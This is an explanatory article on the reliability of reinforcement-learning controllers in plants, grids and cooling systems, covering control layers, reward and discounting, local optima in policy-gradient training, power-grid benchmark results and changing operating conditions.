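# Reliability of reinforcement-learning controllers in safety-relevant infrastructure: local optima, changing conditions and assurance

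## What a learned controller does in a plant or network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Researchers developed most of its methods on games and robots, but companies and public agencies now also use it on live infrastructure. Programs trained this way move two valves on a distillation column in Japan, run part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and set the speed limits that drivers see on a stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

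Operators adopt these controllers mainly to save energy and labour, but two recurring problems can make them unreliable. Training can end at a way of running the plant that works better than any slight variation of it but much worse than some quite different way. The plant or network can also change after training, as when pipes foul, a contractor replaces a pump or traffic shifts to another route. How much harm either problem can do depends on what the learned program controls and on what surrounds it.

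### The layers of control

The lowest and fastest layer of control in a plant consists of feedback loops. Each loop reads a sensor, compares the reading with a set point (a target value, such as chilled water at 7 °C), and adjusts a valve or a pump's speed to reduce the difference. These loops usually use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, traces to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. PID control adds a term for the present error, a term for the error accumulated so far, and a term for how fast the error is changing. It works well for holding the water at 7 °C, but it doesn't determine whether 7 °C is a sensible target that day.

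Supervisory control chooses the target. In a small building it may be a timetable. In a refinery it is often advanced process control, software that uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new set points to the PID loops in real time. Yokogawa lists the software's weaknesses as sudden vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes in the machinery. Yokogawa also sells the learned alternative, so its list is not neutral, but it is uncontroversial that a model-based controller is only as good as its model.

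Human operators supervise both layers. They change set points, switch loops to manual, start and stop equipment, and handle whatever the automation cannot.

The protection system is separate, with its own sensors and logic, and does not optimise anything. When a pressure or temperature crosses a limit, the system forces the equipment into a safe state, usually by shutting it down. For example, it trips a compressor, closes a fuel valve, or drops the control rods into a reactor. Engineers keep it independent so that one fault cannot disable both the controller and the protection against it.

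### Where the learned policy goes

A policy is the rule that maps measurements to control actions. In a learned controller it is usually a neural network, and designers usually put it in the supervisory layer. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) calls learned policies that drive actuators directly "rarely acceptable in safety-critical industrial environments". One cautious arrangement leaves the PID loop in charge of the valve and lets the policy adjust only the loop's gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts. The plant then keeps its existing safety certification. The supervisory layer also allows more time for the neural network's added computation, whereas a control loop may have to finish every cycle within milliseconds.

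Engineers also choose how much authority to give the policy. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa slide deck (Chai, 2026), describes a progression from people deciding and acting, to software advising while people act, to software deciding and acting while people oversee it. A Kyoto brewery used software as an adviser, according to Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*. A Yokogawa algorithm worked out a temperature schedule for fermenting beer. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand, which gave a chance to catch mistakes before they reached the tank. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

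At the distillation column in Japan, by contrast, a learned policy has direct control of a narrow task, adjusting two waste-heat valves. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a chemical company, and separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Waste heat from other parts of the plant warms the column, and steam makes up the shortfall. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand, every 10 to 15 minutes according to Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). ENEOS had already tried model predictive control and rule-based automation on the column without success, according to Chai's slides. The learned policy ran for 35 days in early 2022 and then for almost a year in a field test, after which the companies agreed to adopt it formally (Yokogawa, 2023).

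Where the policy runs is also changing. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that runs on a separate computer and exchanges data with the plant's control system over a standard industrial protocol. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main control system, with AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that the learned policy in this version is a block inside the field controller, the same device that runs the PID loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens. AI agents wrote that account and no person checked it before publication, so these details need some caution. If they are right, learned control becomes much easier to adopt, since Yokogawa has installed more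 than 30,000 CENTUM systems, but it also shares hardware with the loops that would have to carry on without it.

### A cooling plant as a learning problem

A system that chills water to cool a data hall can illustrate the terms of reinforcement learning. In this example, the policy acts every five minutes.

The *state* is everything about the plant that affects what happens next. The policy receives measurements of only part of it, such as outdoor temperature and humidity, heat from the servers, water temperatures, and which chillers are on. Scale building up inside a condenser, for instance, may not show on any single gauge. The *action* is the policy's output, such as a chilled-water set point between 6 and 12 °C.

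The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to each step. A simple version is

reward = −(electricity used, in kWh) − 50 × (degrees by which the hall exceeds 27 °C).

The second term penalizes temperatures above the limit but does not prevent them. Under this formula, the controller earns a higher reward by letting the hall run one degree too warm for five minutes whenever that saves more than 50 kWh. Gopalakrishnan, explaining how Yokogawa's software stays within bounds, first told his interviewer that it "cannot cross beyond those boundaries", and then described a penalty that grows as the process drifts from the desired outcome. These are different protections, because a penalty makes crossings less likely in training, while blocking one at run time takes a separate check on the policy's output.

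A policy that looked only at the next five minutes would run the plant badly, so training aims at the *return*, the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The choice of γ can determine whether a controller learns to make savings that arrive hours later. Suppose the plant could save electricity by chilling a storage tank at night, when the air is cool, for use ten hours (120 steps) later. With γ = 0.99, that saving keeps about 30% of its full weight. With γ = 0.9, it keeps about three millionths of its full weight, so training would in effect never reward the night-time chilling. Operators would not discover this from the finished controller's energy bill, which might still be lower than before.

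Finally, the *value function* is a learned estimate of the return. V(s) estimates the return that follows from state s if the policy carries on as it is. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. If Q for "9 °C" comes out higher than Q for "7 °C" on a mild evening, training shifts the policy toward 9 °C. Many algorithms learn Q by moving each estimate toward

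r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Each estimate therefore rests partly on another estimate, and an error in one place can spread to others.

### Where the training happens

A policy can learn from experience on the live plant, which provides real data, but its mistakes then affect real equipment. Exploration, meaning trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their effects, might overheat the hall. Learning this way is also slow, because a year of operation covers only one summer, even though one decision every five minutes adds up to about 105,000 decisions.

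Learning from past logs carries no such risk, but the logs cover only what the operators and the old controller did. If nobody ran the water at 11 °C in July, the logs contain no evidence about that setting. A simulator allows any experiment, at any speed, without risk to equipment. However, the simulator differs from the real plant, a problem called simulator mismatch, and a policy can come to depend on features that only the simulator has.

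Real projects mix these. Donepudi and colleagues describe Yokogawa's sequence, which is to collect two years of process history, use deep learning to build a simulator from it, train the policy in that simulator, then install the policy on site with a report on its performance. Because the simulator is learned from logs, it extrapolates in conditions where operators rarely ran the plant, and the policy trains on those extrapolations.

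Yokogawa emphasises how quickly its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), learns. The company developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology from a method for training robots. Donepudi and colleagues report stable control of simulated distillation after about 30 learning iterations. That figure is a useful measure of how fast a policy settles in the simulator, but it gives little indication of how many unusual situations the policy has encountered. Gopalakrishnan also said that the method avoids "overdependency on simulator accuracy", but gave no measurements. His estimate of one to two years for a whole deployment is more informative. The modelling itself can go faster, but Yokogawa wants the result tested and validated before it controls the process. He added that some customers have pushed for a quicker start.

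### Frozen, retrained or still learning

A frozen policy keeps the parameters it had when it went live. It still responds to new measurements, as a thermostat does, but the rule it follows stays fixed. Engineers replace a retrained policy at intervals with one trained on newer data. For example, DeepMind's cooling controller BCOOLER got a new policy every day in its two live trials. A continual learner keeps updating its policy while it operates.

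It can be hard to find out which of these a given plant has. Trade literature often uses the word "adaptive", which could describe any of them. Electronic Design states that reinforcement-learning systems "continuously update their control policy", yet describes most industrial deployments as trained offline and then validated, with only limited learning online. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as "constantly learning" and also say that it does not need retraining for every operational change.

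It is unclear whether the model controlling the ENEOS column kept learning in operation. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the company modified the model before the year-long run, using data from ENEOS on how it had behaved. For the three years of full operation since, Chai reports zero "model change and tuning". Chai also reports on the same slide that the model learned new process dynamics after the plant was modified in the second year. Taken literally, these claims conflict. Either the parameters stayed the same, so the model learned nothing and ordinary feedback coped with the modified plant, or they changed, and "zero" must mean that no engineer changed them by hand. The first seems likelier, because Yokogawa trains its policies off site, but the slide does not settle it. An engineer assessing the column would need to know which is true, because a frozen policy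 can go out of date, while one that keeps learning can turn into something nobody has tested.

### Performance, robustness, safety and reliability

Claims about learned controllers often confuse four properties, and a controller can have some of them without the others. Performance is how well the controller does its job in ordinary conditions, for example how much electricity it uses per unit of cooling. Robustness is how much of that performance remains when conditions differ from those in training. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, equipment or the surroundings. Reliability is the probability that the controller does what the plant requires for a stated time under stated conditions.

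A cooling policy that keeps the hall at 16 °C all year may be safe, robust and reliable but use far too much energy. No operator would call a policy reliable if it tripped a chiller every month, even if it performed well by saving 12% of energy on average. The average doesn't reveal such failures because a few bad hours barely change a yearly energy figure.

The evidence from ENEOS is strongest on performance. The policy cut steam use by about 40%, though Le Fil IA notes that the comparison is with manual operation. That means busy operators at two valves, so we don't know how the policy would compare with a well-designed automatic controller, though ENEOS had failed to get one. There is also some evidence of robustness. Chai reports stable running through seasonal temperature swings of 40 °C, and Donepudi and colleagues report that the policy resumed after a routine shutdown without retraining.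 Three years of use is encouraging on reliability, but neither source gives the data needed to estimate a failure rate, such as how often operators took over, how many hours the policy was switched off, and how many alarms there were.

### When a separate protection system is not enough

Even if an independent system will shut the plant down in time, a learned controller can still be a safety problem if it affects how often that system has to act, if shutting down is itself harmful, or if the system does not cover every way the controller could do damage.

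The frequency of these demands matters because protection systems sometimes fail. If a protection system fails on one demand in 100 and the old controller caused one demand every ten years, an unprotected event would happen about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller saves energy by running closer to the limit and causes one demand a year, an unprotected event would happen about once in 100 years, even with the same protection system.

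Shutting down a reactor can also be dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* deals with a submarine whose reactor loses a coolant pump. The standard response is to drop the control rods, which protects the reactor but leaves the vessel at sea without its main source of power. The alternative is to run the reactor at low output on natural circulation, where temperature differences move the coolant without a pump. Conventional controllers struggle in this state because their models no longer hold, so the paper trains a policy for it. The paper tests the policy on a simplified simulation that includes the pitching of the vessel and cascading faults, approximates it with a more transparent model to see what it learned, and measures its sensitivity to modelling errors. The sensitivity test is crucial because if engineers cannot model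 the degraded reactor well enough for a conventional controller, the simulator used to train the policy may also be inaccurate.

Some harm never triggers a protection system. A motorway has no automatic trip, and a bad speed limit causes harm through the drivers who obey it, or through the difference in speed between them and those who don't. In a cooling plant, a policy that keeps switching compressors on and off may wear them out without crossing any limit.

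A controller is safety-relevant, wherever it sits on the control diagram, if its behaviour can change the likelihood or severity of harm even with all the other layers in place.

### Present use and the Fadhili gas plant

Reinforcement learning still has few confirmed uses on working infrastructure, mostly in cooling, chemical processing and road traffic. The submarine reactor is a simulation, and researchers have trained power-grid controllers in simulators too. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, has a different role in plants. Gopalakrishnan told Control Global that it can produce recommendations for operators but is not yet ready for closed-loop control, where software acts on the process without waiting for a person.

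The Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant uses learned control at the centre of a hazardous process. Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. An acid gas removal unit washes the gas with a solution of amines that absorb both. Steam then heats the solution to drive off the acid gases so that the plant can reuse the solution. Circulating less solution saves steam and pumping power, but circulating too little leaves hydrogen sulphide in the product.

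Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several FKDPP agents, separate learned policies that work together, were controlling this unit "directly and autonomously". Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it, and evaluated their reliability and validity. It then connected them to the plant's existing CENTUM VP control system to use the plant's safety functions. The companies introduced the agents section by section over three phases, until they controlled the core process. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, ran more steadily, and needed far fewer manual interventions, despite changes in ambient conditions.

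The order of work is sensible because phasing limits how much of the plant a bad policy can upset, and the existing safety functions do not depend on successful training. The results are much harder to judge. The announcement gives no test period and no baseline, so the savings could be relative to manual operation, a well-tuned conventional controller, or an unusually poor month. "Amine usage" might mean the amount in circulation or the amount the plant loses and has to replace. There are no figures for the purity of the treated gas, the one measurement that would show whether the savings came from reducing the safety margin. Yokogawa also does not explain what its reliability evaluation consisted of, which safety functions it used, whether the policies are frozen, or how often operators or automatic limits overrode them. It reports no failures but does not say whether it tracked them.

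Yokogawa described the installation as still "undergoing a detailed evaluation". Gopalakrishnan called it a proof of concept in an interview with Chemical Processing that December. In April 2026 Control Global repeated the percentages and again said the evaluation was in progress. Chai's slides of July 2026 use the ENEOS column as their process-control example and include no results from Fadhili. The agents may well have run without trouble throughout, but the public figures are still the initial ones, which come from the two companies with the most interest in good results.

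## How training ends at a poor policy

Most training methods improve a policy in small steps. The training program runs the current policy, estimates which small change would raise the return, makes that change and repeats. Progress stops when no small change helps. If a very different policy would do better, training has ended at a local optimum.

### A plant with two configurations

Suppose a cooling plant can run on one large chiller (configuration A) or two small ones (configuration B), and the policy chooses between them every five minutes. Each step earns a reward of 1 in A and 1.2 in B. A step spent switching in either direction earns −3, because starting a chiller wastes energy and causes wear. The discount factor is 0.99.

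A policy that always stays in A has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A policy that switches to B and stays there has a higher return of −3 + 0.99 × 120 = 115.8.

Now suppose training starts from a policy that stays in A and would go straight back to A if it ever found itself in B. An engineer could easily produce such a policy by making it imitate operators who always used the large chiller. The training program evaluates a single switch to B, with the existing policy in charge afterwards. That is worth

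−3 − 0.99 × 3 + 0.99² × 100 = 92.04.

Since 92.04 is less than 100, the program does not change what the policy does in A. Changing only what the policy does in B does not affect the return, because the plant never reaches B. The return can improve only if the policy changes in both configurations at once.

The policy also has to change a lot. Compared with staying in A, a round trip to B loses 8 in reward on the two switching steps and gains 0.2 for every step in B. With discounting, the trip lowers the return unless the plant spends at least 41 steps in B, almost three and a half hours.

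Operators would probably never notice that training had ended at a poor policy, because every temperature stays in range and no alarm sounds. The training record also looks normal, because the return levels off as it does when training succeeds.

### Why the update stops

The simplest policy-gradient method stores a separate probability π(a|s) for each action a in each state s. Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, give the gradient of the return J as

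∂J/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s, a).

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits the current policy makes to state s, and Q is the action value, as before. The update adds a small multiple of this gradient to each probability, then adjusts the probabilities so that they again sum to one. This shifts probability from actions with a lower Q to those with a higher Q.

In configuration A, staying has a Q of 100 and switching has a Q of 92.04. The policy already stays with probability one, so the update changes nothing. In configuration B, staying for one more step has a Q of 96.24 and returning at once has a Q of 96. A nonzero update in B would push the policy toward staying, which is the first half of the change it needs, but the update is zero because d(B) is zero.

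Koren and colleagues prove the general rule that a policy is a stopping point of this update exactly when, in every state it visits, no action has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice. The rule places no condition on states the policy never visits, whereas a globally optimal policy must choose well in every state that could matter.

A neural network has shared parameters θ instead of separate probabilities. The usual form of the gradient, which Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, also use, is

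∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))].

The bracketed term on the right is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The training program estimates the expectation E from states and actions that the current policy produces, so the estimate still leaves out B. Training in A can also change the policy's behaviour in B, because the network uses the same parameters for both, but there is no reason to expect an improvement.

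### Other faults that look the same

A disappointing policy can also come from the wrong objective. If the designer of the two-chiller plant had chosen a discount factor of 0.9, staying in A would be worth 10 and moving to B would be worth 7.8. Staying in A would then be the best policy by the designer's measure, and a better search method would lead to the same result. A reward that leaves out some of the electricity B saves could have the same effect.

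Training can also end at a poor policy because the policy class, the set of policies the program can choose from, contains no good controller. If the policy receives no measurement of which chillers are running, it cannot learn to switch in A but not in B. More training will not help until an engineer adds the measurement or gives the policy some memory of its past actions.

Finally, training may have stopped too early. Engineers can test this by resuming it, although the return can stay flat for a long time before it rises.

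### What linear control proves

For some linear systems, control theorists can check whether gradient search finds the best possible controller, because they can calculate that controller by another method. One example is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the present state and the action. The cost is quadratic in the state and the action, and the policy is a matrix K that multiplies the measured state. Even in this simple problem, the cost is not a convex function of K, so a local search might stop before reaching the best K.

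Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that it does not. Policy-gradient methods reach the global optimum, and the computation and data they need grow only polynomially with the relevant quantities of the problem. Duan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization Landscape of Policy Gradient Methods for Discrete-time Static Output Feedback*, restate the key property as an inequality of the form

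J(K) − J* ≤ c ‖∇J(K)‖²,

where J is now a cost, J* is the lowest possible cost and c is a constant. Wherever the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so K must be optimal.

The result holds only if the search starts from a controller that already stabilises the plant and the random starting states vary in every direction. The constant c grows without limit as the variation in any one direction shrinks to zero. Training on the two-chiller plant fails for much the same reason, because it never gives the program some of the data it needs.

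The regulator also requires sensors that measure the full state, which few real plants have. In static output feedback, the policy multiplies only the available measurements by a gain matrix. Duan and colleagues explain that the stabilising controllers can then form several disconnected regions, each with its own local minima or saddle points (places where the gradient is zero but the cost still falls in some direction). The cost rises to infinity at the edge of each region, so a search that takes small downhill steps cannot cross between regions. They prove only that gradient methods reach some point where the gradient is zero. Hu and Zheng (2022) point out in *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* that the quality of the result depends heavily on where the search starts.

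Giving the controller memory makes disconnected regions less of a problem. A controller with memory, called a dynamic controller, has internal variables that it updates from each new measurement. It is "full-order" if it has as many of these variables as the plant has state variables. The stabilising full-order controllers form at most two disconnected regions, and each region contains an equivalent of every controller in the other, so a search loses nothing by being confined to one of them.

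Hu and Zheng illustrate the gap with an unstable plant and two controllers that stabilise it. The second controller is the first with the sign of its internal variable reversed, so both send identical actions to the plant. Averaging their parameters gives a controller that sends no action, and the plant's state diverges.

Linear quadratic Gaussian control adds random disturbances and sensor noise to the regulator problem. Zheng and Tang (2026) settled an open question about it in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* by proving that every local minimum among full-order controllers is global. A search can still stall at a saddle point, but they also showed how to rewrite the stalled controller, without changing its behaviour, so that the search can continue downhill.

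The guarantee does not extend to smaller controllers. One of Zheng and Tang's counterexamples is an oscillator with two state variables and no damping. The controller has a single internal variable ξ, which it updates from the measurement y to produce the action u:

dξ/dt = aξ + by, u = cξ.

Stability and cost depend only on a and on the product β = bc. The controller stabilises the plant in two separate regions. In the first, a is below −1 and β is negative, and the best controller (a ≈ −7.22, β ≈ −4.10) has a cost of 7.44. In the second, a lies between −1 and 0 and β lies between 0 and −a, and the best controller (a ≈ −0.30, β ≈ 0.22) has a cost of 17.97.

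A search that starts in the second region therefore ends at 2.4 times the cost it could have reached. To leave that region, the search would have to pass through β = 0, where the action no longer responds to the measurement and nothing damps the oscillation. The resulting controller is stable and any slight change makes it worse, so an engineer who had not seen the alternative might accept it.

Zheng and Tang's other example shows a separate problem, a policy class that is too small. For a slightly different plant, the best controller with one internal variable has a cost of about 5.66, and the best with two has a cost of about 5.60. The search finds the best controller in the restricted class, and the restriction raises the cost by only about 1%.

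Adding one internal variable to the controller with a cost of 17.97 allows the search to reduce that cost further. This suggests that larger policies may have fewer points where training gets stuck, which would benefit neural networks. However, the proof covers linear plants with quadratic costs, whereas real cooling plants have chillers that are either on or off and set points with hard limits.

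### Why live plants make it worse

On a live plant, operators have good reasons to restrict exploration. A trial of configuration B must run for 41 steps to break even, and an operator who sees higher consumption after half an hour will probably end it. Koren and colleagues note that policy gradient reaches the global optimum if training can start in every state with some probability, but that this cannot be done safely in applications such as self-driving cars. The guarantee is therefore least likely to hold in systems where mistakes are most serious.

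Logs from a fixed baseline controller contain few distinct actions. If the controller runs the water at 7 °C on every hot afternoon, the logs can't be used to separate the effect of the water temperature from the effect of the heat. A model trained on them can predict the plant's behaviour accurately without using the set point. At one stage, DeepMind's BCOOLER project had a model that didn't use its action inputs.

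Logged data can even make the better policy look worse. Suppose operators once tried B for two hours, or 24 steps. The log would show a gain of 4.8 from running in B and a loss of 8 from the two switches. A program that compared that day's total with an ordinary day's would rate B as worse.

Penalties can also teach a policy to do nothing. Early in training, a policy handles unfamiliar states badly and is penalized for it, so the quickest way to improve is to avoid those states. In one of Koren and colleagues' simulations, the policy had to cross a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal worth +10, and two squares near the start carried a penalty of 10. The policy began by moving at random. Trained with ordinary policy gradient and a small learning rate, it learned to avoid the penalty squares and ended up staying at the start.

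Some designers have anticipated this. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) mentions a competition entry whose documentation describes limiting the penalty to −10 to avoid "fear", although the entry's code did not match its documentation.

### Trained policies and simple rules on simulated grids

The survey also compares trained policies with very simple alternatives in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, using a grid of 14 substations. When a power line approaches its limit, a controller can relieve it by changing how lines, generators and loads connect inside a substation. If the controller fails, overloaded lines disconnect, their power moves to other lines, and the grid can black out.

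The do-nothing agent never intervenes. The greedy agent simulates each of 133 possible actions one five-minute step ahead and picks the one that minimises the load on the most heavily loaded line. The trained agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The greedy and trained agents act only when some line exceeds 95% of its limit. In the harder version of the test, a simulated opponent also disconnects lines.

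| Agent | Steps survived, no attacks | Steps survived, with attacks | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% | under 0.1 ms |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% | about 370 ms |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% | about 2 ms |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% | about 2 ms |

The trained policies did much better than inaction but worse than a rule that looks one step ahead. Van der Sar and colleagues extended training under attack from 100,000 to 500,000 interactions, but performance had already levelled off, so insufficient training does not seem to explain that result. Without attacks, the choice of reward does not seem to be the cause, since six reward functions all gave survival between about 84% and 89%.

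Other settings mattered more. Combining the best choices from all the experiments raised survival without attacks to 96.9%, and one variant reached 98.7%. The same algorithm could therefore find much better policies than the one it first converged to. With attacks, the combined agent survived 8.6% of steps. Neither version beat the greedy agent.

This does not prove that the first policy was a local optimum. The greedy agent runs a simulator before every decision, which gives it information the trained policy lacks. In the tests, that simulator also closely resembles the grid the agent controls. On a real grid, errors in the simulator could remove some of the greedy agent's advantage.

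The experiments also show why training so easily ends at inaction. The policy survived only 45% of steps when van der Sar and colleagues let it intervene once a line reached 80% of its limit, in both training and testing, but 97% when they made it wait until 99%. Doing nothing is usually right on this grid, so a policy has to learn a few exceptions, and most of its early attempts to intervene will make things worse.

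A greedy rule becomes slow on larger grids. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) used a 35-substation grid with 66,918 possible substation actions. At about 2.8 ms per action, the speed in the smaller test, checking them all would take around three minutes of every five-minute step, and each simulation probably takes longer on a larger grid. Lehna and colleagues therefore used a search to select 508 promising actions in advance.

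They then compared a trained agent with an improved rule-based agent on a scale where 0 means no better than doing nothing and 80 means completing every scenario. Over 30 random seeds, the rule-based agent averaged 48.90 and the trained agent 49.12, a difference well within what chance could produce. The trained agent was faster, but it also relied on hand-written rules for reconnecting lines and restoring the original layout.

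Training started from a network that imitated the rule-based agent, so the trained policy may have stayed close to that starting point. However, the two agents routed power through different parts of the grid, which suggests that quite different policies can earn almost the same score.

### When a small update ruins a good policy

Similar policies can have very different returns, contrary to the assumption in the examples so far. Rahn and colleagues showed in 2023, using simulated robots, that a trained policy can perform well and then have its return collapse after one more ordinary update.

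*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) uses a method to measure how much a policy's return depends on which training data came last. The method applies a single update to a trained policy, using a random batch of training data, then runs the updated policy and records its return. It repeats this from the same original policy with other batches. The spread of the recorded returns shows how strong this dependence is.

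For standard PPO on a simulated two-legged walker, the standard deviation of these returns was 799. Jabs and colleagues reduced it to 196 by training the value function to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalising extreme outcomes. This also narrowed the spread for two other simulated robots, a hopper and a four-legged "ant", but widened it from 265 to 413 for a fourth, HalfCheetah. Each result is an average over ten training runs. The method looks useful, but it needs testing on each system where it would be used.

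Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for such jagged returns. Two runs of a system that start almost identically may drift apart. If the gap between them grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect, the return may have no gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and gradient search then has no reliable direction to follow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this can happen when the gap grows by more than about 1% per step.

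The theory concerns returns over an unlimited future. Over a finite period, a system with smooth dynamics has a smooth return, although it may still be very steep. Nearby runs converge in a well-damped cooling loop, so it is probably less exposed to steep changes in return than a robot that can fall over. However, a plant's return can still drop abruptly. If a compressor trips at a fixed pressure, a slightly higher set point can cause a shutdown.

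The risk with a frozen policy is that engineers freeze the wrong version. If they test one version and then allow even one more update before installation, they have not tested the policy they install. With a retrained policy, the same risk arises each time a new version replaces the old one.

### Restarts, randomness, populations and lookahead

One remedy is to train several times from different starting policies and keep the best result. In Zheng and Tang's oscillator example, one start in each region would be enough to find the better controller. Restarts help much less if every starting policy imitates the same operators. In the two-chiller plant, every such training run would start in A and stay there.

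In a simulator, a less demanding variation is to start some episodes in configuration B. Training then includes visits to B, so the update can act on the slightly higher Q for staying there. Once the policy stays in B with a probability above about 98% at each step, switching from A also becomes worthwhile, and training can find the better policy.

Koren and colleagues show the same effect on a "ladder" of five states where only the top one gives a reward. When policy gradient training always started in the bottom state, with a policy of moving down, the agent never left that state. When training started equally often in each state, the agent found the reward, though slowly.

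However, the advantage of staying in B is at first only 0.24 on a value of about 96, so an error of 0.25% in the learned value function could hide it. The simulator also has to represent B accurately, which is hard if the plant has rarely run in B.

An entropy bonus rewards randomness, so the policy keeps trying different actions. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) tested this in a small grid world where the gradient could be computed exactly. Training without the bonus still ended at poor policies, so sampling noise was not the only cause. Adding the bonus led to better policies. In larger environments, more random policies smoothed the relation between parameters and return, but the benefit depended on the environment.

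If the two-chiller policy switches at random on more than about 2% of steps, moving to B is no longer worthwhile, because the plant rarely stays there long enough to make up for the loss from switching. A bonus strong enough to make the policy visit B often could therefore prevent it from learning that moving there is better. Engineers would have to start with plenty of randomness and reduce it during training, but even the early phase might be unacceptable on a live plant.

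Population methods train or test many policies at once and build on the successful ones. Lehna and colleagues report that one such evolutionary method won both tracks of a 2020 power-grid competition. The result is encouraging, but the winning entry could also adjust generators and reconnect lines, so the win does not show how much the population contributed. A population of slight variations on one policy would not help the two-chiller plant, because every policy in it would visit B only briefly.

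Lookahead addresses the problem most directly. Koren and colleagues replace Q(s, a) in the update with the value of taking the best sequence of actions for the next m steps and then following the existing policy. They prove that increasing m can only remove stopping points, and that with unlimited lookahead only globally optimal policies remain. Four steps were enough on the ladder, but lookahead made almost no difference on randomly generated problems where every state led easily to every other.

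The two-chiller plant would need a lookahead of 41 steps, which requires a model that is accurate over almost three and a half hours, including in a configuration the operators may never have used. Koren and colleagues tested their method only on small problems with known rules and left a version for neural networks to future work. Their method can also make the return fall for a while before it rises, which is harmless in a simulator but would be harder to accept on a plant.

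A different form of lookahead appears to work on larger problems. Lehna and colleagues report that an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, won a 2022 power-grid competition by searching through possible future actions. It also depended on a simulator to predict their effects.

### Whether a safe local optimum is good enough

Plant operators might reply that they do not need the best possible policy. The policy on the ENEOS distillation column saves steam, and nobody has had to show that it is globally optimal. A more thorough search is also more likely to find policies that exploit errors in the simulator. If a policy is safe and clearly better than the old controller, the savings it misses are a commercial matter.

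This is a good argument for accepting a local optimum in the two-chiller plant in normal operation, where the only loss is energy. It is much weaker where inaction is dangerous. On the 14-substation grid, the first PPO policy survived 87% of steps but failed to complete about one episode in five. On a real grid, that failure rate would mean an intolerable number of blackouts, even though the policy is much better than doing nothing.

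The argument also assumes that the plant will stay in the states the policy visited during training. Suppose the large chiller fails and the operators start the two small ones by hand. The plant is now in configuration B, where training never corrected the policy, so the policy's first command is to switch back to the broken chiller. A guard could block that command, as researchers have tried on simulated grids, but a person or another controller would still have to decide how to run the plant.

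## How infrastructure changes around a controller

Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its response to actions, or what earns reward, changes over time. For example, the same command moves more water after a contractor fits a larger valve, and the same kilowatt-hour costs more after a tariff increase. A chiller failure is different if the policy has a measurement of which chillers work, because the plant has entered an unusual state but its response to actions in that state and what earns reward are unchanged. Non-stationarity can turn the best possible policy at installation into a poor one a year later, even though its parameters haven't changed.

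### Sources and pace of change

The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classifies change by the part of the decision problem it affects: states, actions, rewards, transitions (how one state leads to the next) or observations. Common sources of change in infrastructure fit this scheme fairly well.

| Source | Example | What changes | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and weather | Summer heat, a new hall of servers | Transitions | Recurring, with a slow trend |
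| Wear | Scale in a condenser | Transitions | Gradual, then abrupt after cleaning |
| Sensors | A thermometer that reads 1 °C high | Observations | Gradual or abrupt |
| Replaced equipment | A larger valve | Transitions, sometimes actions | Abrupt |
| Network layout | A closed lane, a new power line | Transitions and actions | Abrupt, sometimes recurring |
| Rules | A new tariff or temperature limit | Rewards or permitted actions | Abrupt, usually announced |

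Gradual change gives engineers time to respond but makes it hard to tell when they should. Abrupt change is easier to spot, but the policy may be wrong as soon as it happens. When change is recurring, old data can be useful again, so a cooling policy that discarded its winter data every summer would have to relearn winter conditions each year. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys policies that keep their parameters fixed and adapt by reading a record of recent events. It notes that part of this record goes out of date when conditions change and becomes useful again if the old conditions return.

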